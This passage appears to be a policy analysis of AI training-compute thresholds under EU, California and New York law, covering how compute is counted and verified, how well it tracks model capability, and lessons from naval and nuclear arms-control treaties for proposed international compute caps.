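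California is less free than the EU to correct a badly placed compute threshold. An earlier version of its bill let the Attorney General adjust the definitions, but the legislature removed that power and excluded models below the threshold, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A model trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations is therefore outside the law however capable it is. In the act, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

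California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions in the state's AI law by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and the legislature can accept or ignore them. New York's Department of Financial Services will issue similar yearly reports from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

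### What counts towards the total

The EU threshold applies to "cumulative" compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, this includes all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, the main run on a large body of text | Small experiments and research that only teach the developer's staff something |
| Fine-tuning and any other later training that changes the parameters | Tests of the finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
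| Generating synthetic data (training material written by a model), unless the data is publicly accessible | Failed experiments in generating synthetic data |
| Training any existing models whose parameters the developer builds into the new one | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new one learns from |
| | Training a separate model to score the new one's answers |

A developer must count the compute it uses to generate synthetic data, including data it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find those ten. Compute spent on a failed experiment doesn't count, because nothing from the experiment goes into the model.

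The guidelines' annex does not name reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The compute used to update the parameters clearly counts. The compute used to generate the attempts probably counts too under the general rule, but a developer might argue otherwise.

These distinctions can determine whether a model is above or below a compute threshold. The table adds two kinds of later training to the example model of $9.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The table uses two operations per parameter for each token the model generates and six for each token it trains on.

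| Later training | Total without generation | Total with generation |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes 2.5 trillion tokens and trains on the best 250 billion | $9.75 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.03 \times 10^{25}$ |
| The model writes 600 billion tokens of attempts in reinforcement learning and trains on all of them | $9.96 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.01 \times 10^{25}$ |

Erben and colleagues would have preferred to leave synthetic data out of the count, because developers can reuse it for other models and an auditor would struggle to tell which model had written a given text. But they acknowledged that Recital 111 includes synthetic data.

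The study also considered a developer that combines ten models, each trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP, into one mixture of experts, for a total of $10^{26}$ FLOP. It recommended counting only the largest component, or $10^{25}$ FLOP, but acknowledged that a developer could then hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's guidelines instead count the compute used for all the combined parameters.

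The exception for parent models leaves more room for avoidance. A developer could train a very large model, keep it in-house, and sell a smaller one trained on its outputs, a method called distillation. The compute used to train the parent would not count towards the smaller model's total, although the compute used to generate private training data with the parent would.

Every operation counts the same, whatever its numerical precision. Chips typically perform twice as many operations per second when they work with numbers that have half as many bits. According to Erben and colleagues, models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at either precision, so this rule makes sense for now.

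California's one-sentence rule counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications". Unlike the EU annex, it names reinforcement learning, but it does not mention synthetic data or give a method of calculation. A company could therefore reach different totals for the same model under the two laws.

### Modifying another company's model

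Many companies modify models that other companies have released. The EU guidelines normally treat the modifying company as the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The limit is set relative to the original's training compute because training a larger model on the same amount of text takes more compute.

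If a company modifying a model can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk, and about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP for other general-purpose models. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

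The one-third rule allows large modifications to very large models. A third of the $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$, so a company could use $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider. A new model trained with that much compute would be over the EU threshold.

The rules can also leave a gap when the original model is just below the threshold. Suppose the original took $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and another company adds $2.5 \times 10^{24}$. The modified model's total is $1.05 \times 10^{25}$, which is above the threshold, but the addition is less than a third of the original compute. On a plain reading, neither company has to notify anyone. However, the Commission calls the one-third rule only "indicative" and could treat the second company as a provider if the model's capabilities had changed significantly.

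California's definition of a frontier developer covers those who have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to exceed the law's compute threshold. A company that lightly modifies someone else's frontier model therefore seems to fall outside the definition.

### Who reports the number and who can check it

In the EU, developers calculate their own models' training compute. They must estimate it before the main training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute, because any further training it does on the model adds to the total.

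Erben and colleagues think developers usually know one to three weeks before the final training run begins that a model will exceed the compute threshold. Developers then have two weeks to report it, so the Commission may hear about the model around the time training starts, when there is no finished model to test.

The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent of the reported figure. If a developer reports $9.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, the true total could be between $6.7 \times 10^{24}$ and $1.25 \times 10^{25}$. That margin is close to the accuracy American engineers claimed for measuring a Soviet nuclear test from a nearby hole. Unlike those engineers, who were measuring a rival's explosion, an AI developer measures its own training run and has a reason to prefer a low figure.

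The Commission can ask for documents and compare the two methods of calculation. When some information is missing, the methods can differ by up to a factor of two. An outsider who knows only the number of chips and the length of the run can estimate the total only to within about a factor of three, because chips typically achieve between 20 and 60 percent of their peak speed. For 4,000 H100s running for 70 days, the total would be between $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ and $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

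The methods can agree even when a report is dishonest, because a developer could understate both its training tokens and the speed of its chips, much as a navy could understate both a cruiser's draft and its displacement. Records from an independent cloud company would be harder to falsify, but Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission access to them. No such independent records exist for a developer that owns its data centres.

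Finding an undeclared training run is harder still. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, keeping a register of big computing clusters, and protecting employees who report violations. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, though better training methods could also explain that performance.

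Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who file false reports up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

California does not require developers to report training compute. The report they must publish with each new frontier model covers such things as the model's languages and intended uses. The state's yearly review must consider how easily someone other than the developer could verify whether a model is covered. The revenue test is easier to check, since large companies already have audited accounts. Illinois's auditors may be able to examine compute records too, but only large frontier developers must be audited, so audits are a poor way to catch a company that has understated its compute to stay outside the law.

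## How far training compute still tracks AI capability

An accurate count of training compute helps a regulator only if it predicts what a model can do. It did this fairly well for the largest models until about 2024. Since then, developers have relied more on methods that improve a model while adding little or nothing to the count.

### Scaling laws

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. The more probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, the lower its loss. Experiments over several orders of magnitude of compute have found that loss falls smoothly as models and their training data grow, and researchers call these regularities scaling laws. A widely used one, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, has the form

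$$L = E + \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $P$ and $D$ are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other letters on the right are constants fitted to experiments. As *Algorithmic progress in language models* explains, $E$ is the loss that no amount of training removes. The other two terms are the errors that come from a finite model and finite data.

With the constants Hoffmann's team published, a model with 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens should have a loss of about 1.85. Ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and data, lowers the loss to 1.80. The typical probability the model gives the correct token rises only from 15.8 to 16.5 percent. Yet tenfold increases in compute have usually brought large gains on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so nobody can infer a model's abilities directly from its loss.

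Heim and Koessler describe a chain of three imperfect correlations, between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, though on some of these, performance improved again in even larger models. Other abilities seem to appear suddenly as loss declines. They call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk, but they expected its link with risk to weaken gradually.

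Other supporters of compute thresholds rely less on the strength of the correlation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that governments often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained or even released it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests for dangerous capabilities miss kinds of failure nobody has thought of. These are good reasons to want an early warning, but they don't show where to set the threshold.

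### The critics of 2024

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer from the language-model company Cohere, argued that better data, new designs and improvements after the main training run can all raise capability without a matching increase in compute, which makes compute a poor proxy for capability. It drew on an essay by Sara Hooker, who headed Cohere's research lab. It also gave examples of small models outperforming large ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforming Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

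That example compares parameters, which exaggerates the difference in compute. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Llama 3 8B took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and Falcon 180B about $3.8 \times 10^{24}$. The better model had 22 times fewer parameters but used only about five times less compute, so the example still supports Cohere's argument, though less strongly.

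Dean Ball argued in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter from the same year, that a threshold gives AI companies one more reason to use less compute, which they would try to do anyway because compute is a cost. A bank, by contrast, seldom shrinks to escape a rule for large banks, because companies generally want to grow. Ball expected smaller companies to match the capabilities of the largest ones soon afterwards with far less compute.

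The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, now trail the frontier by about four months. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, new frontier capabilities will probably be widely available without restrictions in under a year. In 2025 two Chinese companies released strong open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2. *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that each used about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in pre-training, less than a third of the EU threshold.

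Ball was less accurate about coverage. He thought falling costs would soon bring much of the industry above a fixed threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, but more than two years later only a few models seem to exceed it. Cohere said in July 2024 that existing models probably did not reach the thresholds then in use. The same month, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with almost four times as much compute as the EU threshold.

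### Evidence from 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) provide the most detailed test of the correlation in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much compute, release date and developer each contributed to a model's score.

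Other things being equal, a tenfold increase in training compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a model's score from 50 percent to about 69 percent. Compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores across all the models. At the frontier, however, it explained 77 percent of the performance of the best early model and 88 percent of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best model in the last period.

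These results are compatible because compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold over the period, which outweighed differences in technique. But a legal threshold also has to distinguish between ordinary models whose compute differs by a factor of two or three, and technique matters more at that scale. Mertens and colleagues found that even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from each unit of compute as those at the 10th. That exceeds the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds.

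The study also found that the compute needed to reach a low score, 15 percent after correcting for guesses, fell about 50-fold among major developers. This figure needs caution because it omits most of the compute behind the small model at the end of the comparison, Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training the remainder on the larger model's outputs. The study counts only this last stage, about $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, but training the larger model took roughly $7 \times 10^{23}$. The EU guidelines would count that compute too, because Minitron contains some of the larger model's parameters. Minitron would then have used more compute than the older model it replaced in the comparison.

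### How fast training becomes more efficient

Researchers usually express efficiency gains as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Annual gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Frontier models, mostly pre-training | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
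| MIRI (2025) | Catching up with existing capabilities, 2023 to 2025, including later training | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 for the coming year |
| Epoch AI (2026) | Best guess for all training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to put models on a common scale, because most tests become too easy within a few years. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and gave each model one capability number. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. They then assumed that

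$$\text{capability} = k \ln C + b$$

where $C$ is training compute, $k$ shows how much compute helps, and $b$ rises as methods improve. They estimated $k$ by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. The average was 0.168, but Meta's three families of models gave annual efficiency gains of 4, 5 and 20 times, which is why the overall range is so wide.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach a given level of capability. That amount fell by a factor of 16 a year for the typical level, and by a factor of about 60 under the author's own weighting of the levels. This method naturally gives a faster rate than tracking frontier models, and some recent models may also have trained on material resembling the test questions.

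Comparing models released close together can give absurd estimates of efficiency gains. Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve more than 200-million-fold in a year.

Epoch AI suspects that much of the real gain comes from better data, including text written by stronger models. Some improvements also seem to help large training runs more than small ones. In one experiment the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. If this pattern holds for much larger runs, a single annual rate of improvement will overstate how much developers with little compute can gain.

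### What a fixed threshold of $10^{25}$ lets through

The annual rate determines the effect on a fixed threshold. GPT-4 probably used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so a model trained with exactly $10^{25}$ FLOP in March 2023 would have scored about 1.48 on Ho and colleagues' scale. The table gives the figures for three years later.

| Annual gain | Gain over three years | Compute that $10^{25}$ FLOP is worth at 2023 efficiency | Score of a model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP | Compute needed to match the 2023 model |
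|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ | 2.04 | $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 6 times | 216 times | $2.2 \times 10^{27}$ | 2.39 | $4.6 \times 10^{22}$ |

At the slower rate, a model at the threshold would be almost as capable as GPT-4.5, which scored 2.09. At the faster rate, it would fall between o3-mini and o4-mini, two of OpenAI's 2025 reasoning models. A developer could also match the 2023 model with less than $10^{23}$ FLOP, the amount above which the European Commission normally considers a model general-purpose.

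The calculation assumes that the gain is the same every year and at every scale, that any developer can use the new methods, and that test scores reflect real ability. The first two assumptions are doubtful, because gains seem to depend on scale and companies keep some of their methods secret.

A model at the threshold would still fall behind the frontier. Ho and colleagues found that frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year, or 1.65 over three years, while the model in the table gains at most 0.90. Under EU law, a model's capabilities are compared with those of the most advanced models, so a fixed threshold may even catch too many models. But if the concern is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, improvements in other models do not make the model less dangerous.

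### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 that August. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely broke this pattern, although OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

GPT-4.5 was not clearly a failure of scaling. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* reports that the trend from eight Llama 3 models predicts GPT-4.5's performance well, given about ten times GPT-4's compute. But the model was expensive, and an Epoch analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

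OpenAI had meanwhile found a cheaper way to improve its models. From about September 2024, developers used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. In Epoch's example, which uses illustrative round numbers, a company could match the performance it got from spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training by using the new methods and spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training.

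GPT-5 scored 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale. By their estimate of $k$, achieving that gain through training compute alone would have required about 28 times as much as GPT-4.5 used. But GPT-5 also uses more compute when it answers, so better training does not explain the whole difference.

A compute threshold could therefore cover GPT-4.5 but not its stronger successor. It is unknown whether California's threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP would have done so. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that most state-of-the-art models released since GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 used $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, those models used less than $6 \times 10^{25}$, which is below the American thresholds.

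The count also leaves out most research compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final training runs account for a minority of companies' spending on research compute. Experiments helped OpenAI train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks GPT-5's total development compute, including experiments, was probably higher.

### Capability from outside pre-training

Four sources of capability now matter alongside pre-training, and the law counts them unevenly.

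| Source | EU count | California count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Includes the training; probably includes the model's attempts | Includes it by name |
| Inference compute | Excludes it once training is over | Excludes it |
| Distillation | Excludes the teacher's training, but includes private text that the teacher writes for the student | Includes the student's training; does not mention the teacher |
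| Tools and agent software | Excludes them | Excludes them |

The count includes reinforcement learning but gives each operation the same weight as one in pre-training. Suppose a company spends $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP on pre-training and $9 \times 10^{23}$ on reinforcement learning. The total is $9.9 \times 10^{24}$, just below the EU threshold. If Epoch's tenfold saving applies, the model performs like an older one with $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of pre-training.

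In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised leaving all training after pre-training out of the compute count. This later training usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, although they already estimated that it could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The EU's decision to include it looks wiser now. Epoch reports an estimate that developers can scale up this kind of training tenfold every four months, a pace it expected to last little more than a year. A count of total compute will reflect this training better as its share grows.

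Inference compute can improve a model's answers without changing the model. A user can let it reason for longer or make several attempts. Suppose a model solves a programming problem 20 percent of the time, and automatic tests can recognise a correct solution. Ten independent attempts will produce at least one correct solution with probability

$$1 - 0.8^{10} = 0.89$$

Using ten times as much compute for inference leaves the training compute count unchanged. This method works less well when answers are hard to check or when the model keeps making the same mistake.

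*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes measuring both kinds of compute with a weighted sum of their logarithms:

$$S = w_1 \log C_{\text{training}} + w_2 \log C_{\text{inference}}$$

If a logarithmic measure of compute gives training twice the weight of inference, a hundredfold increase in inference counts as much as a tenfold increase in training. Such a measure is probably closer to what determines performance, but the right weights vary between tasks. A developer knows its training compute before release, whereas each user decides later how much inference to buy. Regulators would probably have to use the highest setting the developer offers, and open-weight models have no such limit.

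Counting inference operations would also become less informative as hardware and software improve. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

A student model distilled from a teacher model needs little training compute of its own. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its larger teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. The student's low total is misleading because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI notes that distillation helps a developer reach existing capabilities with less compute but does not by itself extend the frontier. A compute threshold can therefore catch the first model with a new ability and miss the distilled copies that follow. If another company makes the copies, the teacher's developer may not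 know about them.

Tools let a model do things it can't do on its own, such as look up facts, run calculations and test its code. Agent software breaks a job into steps, keeps notes and has the model retry after an error. If a job has twenty steps and the model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it completes the whole job correctly only 36 percent of the time. Software that detects every error and allows one retry raises the success rate to 99.75 percent for each step and 95 percent for the whole job. Real software misses some errors, but imperfect checking can still help a great deal on long tasks. Anyone can write such software after the model's release, so neither the developer nor a regulator can measure its effect in advance.

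Because of these gaps, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recommends using compute as "a floor, not a ceiling". A model trained with a lot of compute would always face a minimum level of scrutiny, but test results could put a model with less compute at that level or higher.

### Missing figures for 2026 models

There seem to be no public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders cannot tell whether the prediction was right.

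Even the older estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ by a factor of twenty. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. *How to update if pre-training is dead* implies between $3 \times 10^{26}$ and $6 \times 10^{26}$, and ten times GPT-4's compute would be about $2 \times 10^{26}$.

This uncertainty affects the strongest evidence for the proxy. If the high estimate is right, growth in compute accounts for more than all of the improvement from Llama 2 70B, the study's best early model, to GPT-4.5, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient than expected. If the figure is $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and the relationship between compute and scores is unchanged, compute accounts for about 80 percent. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without these outside estimates and found that compute was still the main reason for progress at the frontier, but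 this omitted several of the largest closed models. Both versions exclude reasoning models. When the researchers added the ten they had, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

Outside estimates can also make the correlation look stronger than it is, because someone who guesses a secret model's size partly from its performance has assumed the relationship that the data are supposed to test. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* finds that capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. The effects of the two are hard to separate because compute and methods have improved together.

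The claim that compute explains most frontier performance is therefore well supported for models without reasoning training up to early 2025. For the leading models of 2026, it is a guess. The European Commission can check the claim more easily than outside researchers, because developers must report their compute for models above $10^{25}$ FLOP. But the Commission does not automatically receive figures for models below the threshold, which it would need to find out how much the threshold misses.

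## What the arms-control record implies for compute thresholds

Writers on AI policy disagree about whether older arms treaties are a useful precedent for compute limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the 1922 naval treaty and the 150-kiloton test limit as precedents for a numerical cap on training. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) finds the naval treaty relevant because it set numerical limits on ships nobody had yet developed. *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, rejects the comparison: "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain."

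Lamberth and Scharre (2023) note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile, including conventional ones, because a rival could see a missile but could not easily check whether its warhead was nuclear. They suggest that governments could likewise limit the size or payload of AI-enabled weapons, or the computing hardware behind them, since nobody can see software from outside.

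These papers use the old treaties mainly as precedents for setting a limit, verifying it or withdrawing from it. They do not examine whether compute is drifting away from what it is meant to measure in the ways that tonnage, yield and range did. The pairings and ratings in this table are therefore inferences from the separate histories.

| Route of drift | Arms-control example | AI counterpart | How close |
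|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounting | *Mogami*'s declared weight; disputed Soviet yields | Understated or disputed training runs | Fairly close |
| More power per counted unit | Lighter hulls and better layouts in treaty cruisers | Algorithmic efficiency | Close in kind, but much faster in AI |
| Uncounted qualities | Missile accuracy under the test limit | Inference compute | Close |
| Migration | Carriers and submarines | Distilled models, and systems built from several models | Loose so far |

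### How well each parallel holds

Understating a training run would be more like the case of the *Mogami* than that of the Soviet tests, because developers, like navies, report on their own work. A dispute like the one over Soviet yields could arise if one government tried to estimate the compute used in another country's training run from its chips and electricity use.

Loose definitions are a risk in both fields. The 1922 treaty counted only stores that a navy intended to carry in war, which left some room to understate a ship's tonnage. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, although developers now train largely with 16-bit or smaller numbers. Read literally, the definition would exclude most of the operations in a modern training run. Scher and colleagues count operations in whatever format the developer uses, or their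 16-bit equivalent if that is higher.

Algorithmic efficiency works much like better ship design, but it improves much faster. Welding freed about 5 percent of *Deutschland*'s permitted weight. For AI training, *The Closing Window* (2026) cites efficiency gains of 3 to 60 times a year. Even at the slowest rate, a model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP would match one that needed $10^{26}$ about two years earlier. The weight of steel, guns and engines limited what naval architects could do, and training methods must have limits too, but nobody knows where they are.

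The 1922 treaty also differs from compute thresholds in that it gave the US Navy a new reason to save weight, whereas AI developers already had a reason to save compute.

Inference compute can replace some training compute without being counted, much as accuracy can replace some yield. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only $10^{24}$ in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons at length. These figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

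But engineers build accuracy into a missile once, while users pay for inference each time they run a model. Inference may therefore be easier to regulate than accuracy, since cloud companies already meter it for billing. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and finds that commercial providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. None would be adequate against a technically capable state running its own models. Controls that depend on cloud companies would also miss small models on people's own computers.

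The shift to carriers is the hardest to match with a development in AI. Carriers used a different weapon, the aircraft, which improved mostly for reasons unrelated to the treaties. Distilled models and agent systems still depend on a large trained model, so a true counterpart would be a way of building powerful AI with little need for large training runs. Scher and colleagues forecast that alternatives to deep learning, the method behind today's models, would probably use far less compute.

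Poison gas is a better precedent for systems built from several models. Lamberth and Scharre note that the rules before the First World War banned only gas released from projectiles. Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres and so technically broke no rule. A company could similarly keep to the wording of an AI law by using software to link ten models, each trained with less compute than the threshold.

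### Differences between ships and models

Most AI thresholds trigger duties rather than bans, so a developer that evades one avoids only some testing and paperwork. A state that evaded a naval tonnage limit gained much more, because it got a warship its rivals were not allowed to build. The Missile Technology Control Regime is the best guide to how AI developers will behave, because its range and payload threshold also works as a trigger. India and Russia still advertised their BrahMos missile at 290 kilometres, just below the 300-kilometre line. Some AI developers will probably also report figures just below a threshold, especially smaller developers, for whom the duties are relatively more expensive.

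Tonnage described a finished ship, whereas compute is an input, like the hours a shipyard worked. Regulators can therefore learn the planned figure before the model exists, but a false report is harder to expose later. A navy that captured *Mogami* could have measured her displacement, but a finished model's files don't reveal its training compute, because they show how many parameters it has but not how many tokens the developer trained it on.

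The naval limits also had a different aim from most AI laws. The U.S. Navy describes the 1922 treaty as binding its signatories to a ratio of tonnages, and the U.S. Naval Institute recounts that Britain and Japan objected to the proposed 5:5:3 ratio. If every navy gets 20 percent more fighting power from each ton, the ratio between them stays the same and the treaty still serves its purpose. AI laws mostly aim to protect the public, and everyone is less safe if every developer learns to build a dangerous model with a tenth of the compute. Efficiency gains would therefore be a bigger problem for compute thresholds than for tonnage limits, even if AI efficiency improved no faster than naval efficiency did. The EU's law is a partial exception, since a model's capabilities are judged against those of the most advanced models.

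Anyone who has an AI model's files can copy them for almost nothing, whereas a second battleship cost about as much as the first. Navies met the 1922 limits partly by scrapping ships, but a government cannot scrap a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Compute thresholds also count a training run once, however many copies of the model people run afterwards. In this respect they resemble the 1922 rule for cruisers, which limited the size of each ship but not the number of ships.

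### Proposals for an international cap

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for AI treaties and finds that they commonly set a compute threshold and regulate AI above it. Some ban training above a certain level. The table compares Miotti's draft with one by Scher's group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence until developers can pursue it safely.

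| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Above $10^{24}$ FLOP for new training, or $10^{23}$ for further training of existing models |
| Oversight | From $10^{21}$ FLOP | From $10^{22}$ FLOP |
| What the ban covers | Development, transfer, possession and use | Training |
| Changes to the numbers | Conference at least once a year | Technical body, with American and Chinese vetoes; urgent changes apply at once for 30 days |
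| Other limits | No human-level AI, whatever its compute | Restrictions on research, and monitoring of chip clusters larger than 16 H100s |

Miotti's ban would have covered even the use of GPT-4, which was already well above the limit. Scher and colleagues would allow the continued use of existing models, because by their count 50 to 100 had passed $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025 and anyone could download many of them.

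A cap gives developers a stronger incentive to cheat than a trigger does, because no testing or paperwork can make a larger run legal. It also means they can lawfully build a better model only by improving their methods, just as the tonnage limits pushed navies towards lighter ships. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into more efficient AI and to allow larger training runs only with approved methods. The 1922 treaty had no similar restrictions, so navies were free to study welding and lighter engines.

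The draft's numbers help explain why it includes research restrictions. A run below $10^{22}$ FLOP, a hundredth of the banned level, needs no approval. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, such a run could match today's banned ones in a little over four years, or in just over one year if the rate were sixtyfold. To keep the same control over small clusters at the threefold rate, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 H100s to less than one within three years.

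Of the two historical precedents in the MIRI draft, the 1922 treaty is the better example of a cap that made its members give something up. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the United States agreed to forgo 771,000 tons of capital ships. Scher and colleagues believe the other precedent, the 150-kiloton limit, at least somewhat hindered the development of larger warheads. It may have, but the Soviet Union still deployed new warheads well above the limit.

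R Street thinks the naval treaty favoured Japan, because the other navies had spent years planning around limits that Japan then abandoned. Naval Gazing (2018) considers the treaty good for everyone, and notes that it gave Japan much more tonnage than its economy could have matched in an open race. American shipbuilding during the war supports that judgement. R Street's worry about secret violations is harder to answer, because a state might hide an entire training run, whereas Japan could lie about a battleship's weight but not hide the ship for long.

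Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden computing centres to be the first part of enforcement to fail as thresholds fall. They report that satellites can reliably find centres with roughly 10,000 H100s or more, but may miss smaller ones. A centre with 1,000 H100s could still break the proposed ban fairly quickly, since at 40 percent of peak speed it could perform $10^{24}$ operations in about a month. Tracking every new chip from the factory would help, since few companies can make advanced chips, but it would not find those already in private hands.

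The MIRI draft relies on much closer supervision than the naval treaties did. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector must each give written approval for any run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, another version of the same proposal, is more lenient because it treats 30 days without a reply as approval, unless the international agency asks for more time.

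Finke is more concerned with how a cap should end. He proposes a first phase of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. Members could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre. But even if the limit stays fixed, it becomes less restrictive as methods improve. If efficiency tripled every year, the permitted compute could do as much after five years as 243 times that amount could at the start.

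Finke would drop the exit clause if no country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI, and cites the relative success of the Washington treaty in support. But any member could end that treaty after 1936 with two years' notice, and Japan did. The treaty is therefore better evidence for a long notice period than for having no exit clause.

### Possible repairs

| Repair | Historical result | Promise for AI |
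|---|---|---|
| Scheduled revision | The 1930 treaty closed several gaps left in 1922, but Japan later refused to continue | Good where one regulator can act alone |
| A second criterion | Iraq's missile-diameter limit was easy to check; South Korea built much heavier missiles once its payload limit ended | Good |
| A combined index | The 1929 yardstick helped restart talks, but negotiators went back to tonnage | Poor |
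| Limits by category | They restrained the ships they named, while designers explored the gaps between them | Moderate |
| Direct tests | On-site yield measurement came when testing was nearly over; flight tests exposed Al-Samoud 2 | Good as a second stage |
| Rules for companies | No close precedent in these agreements | Moderate as an addition |

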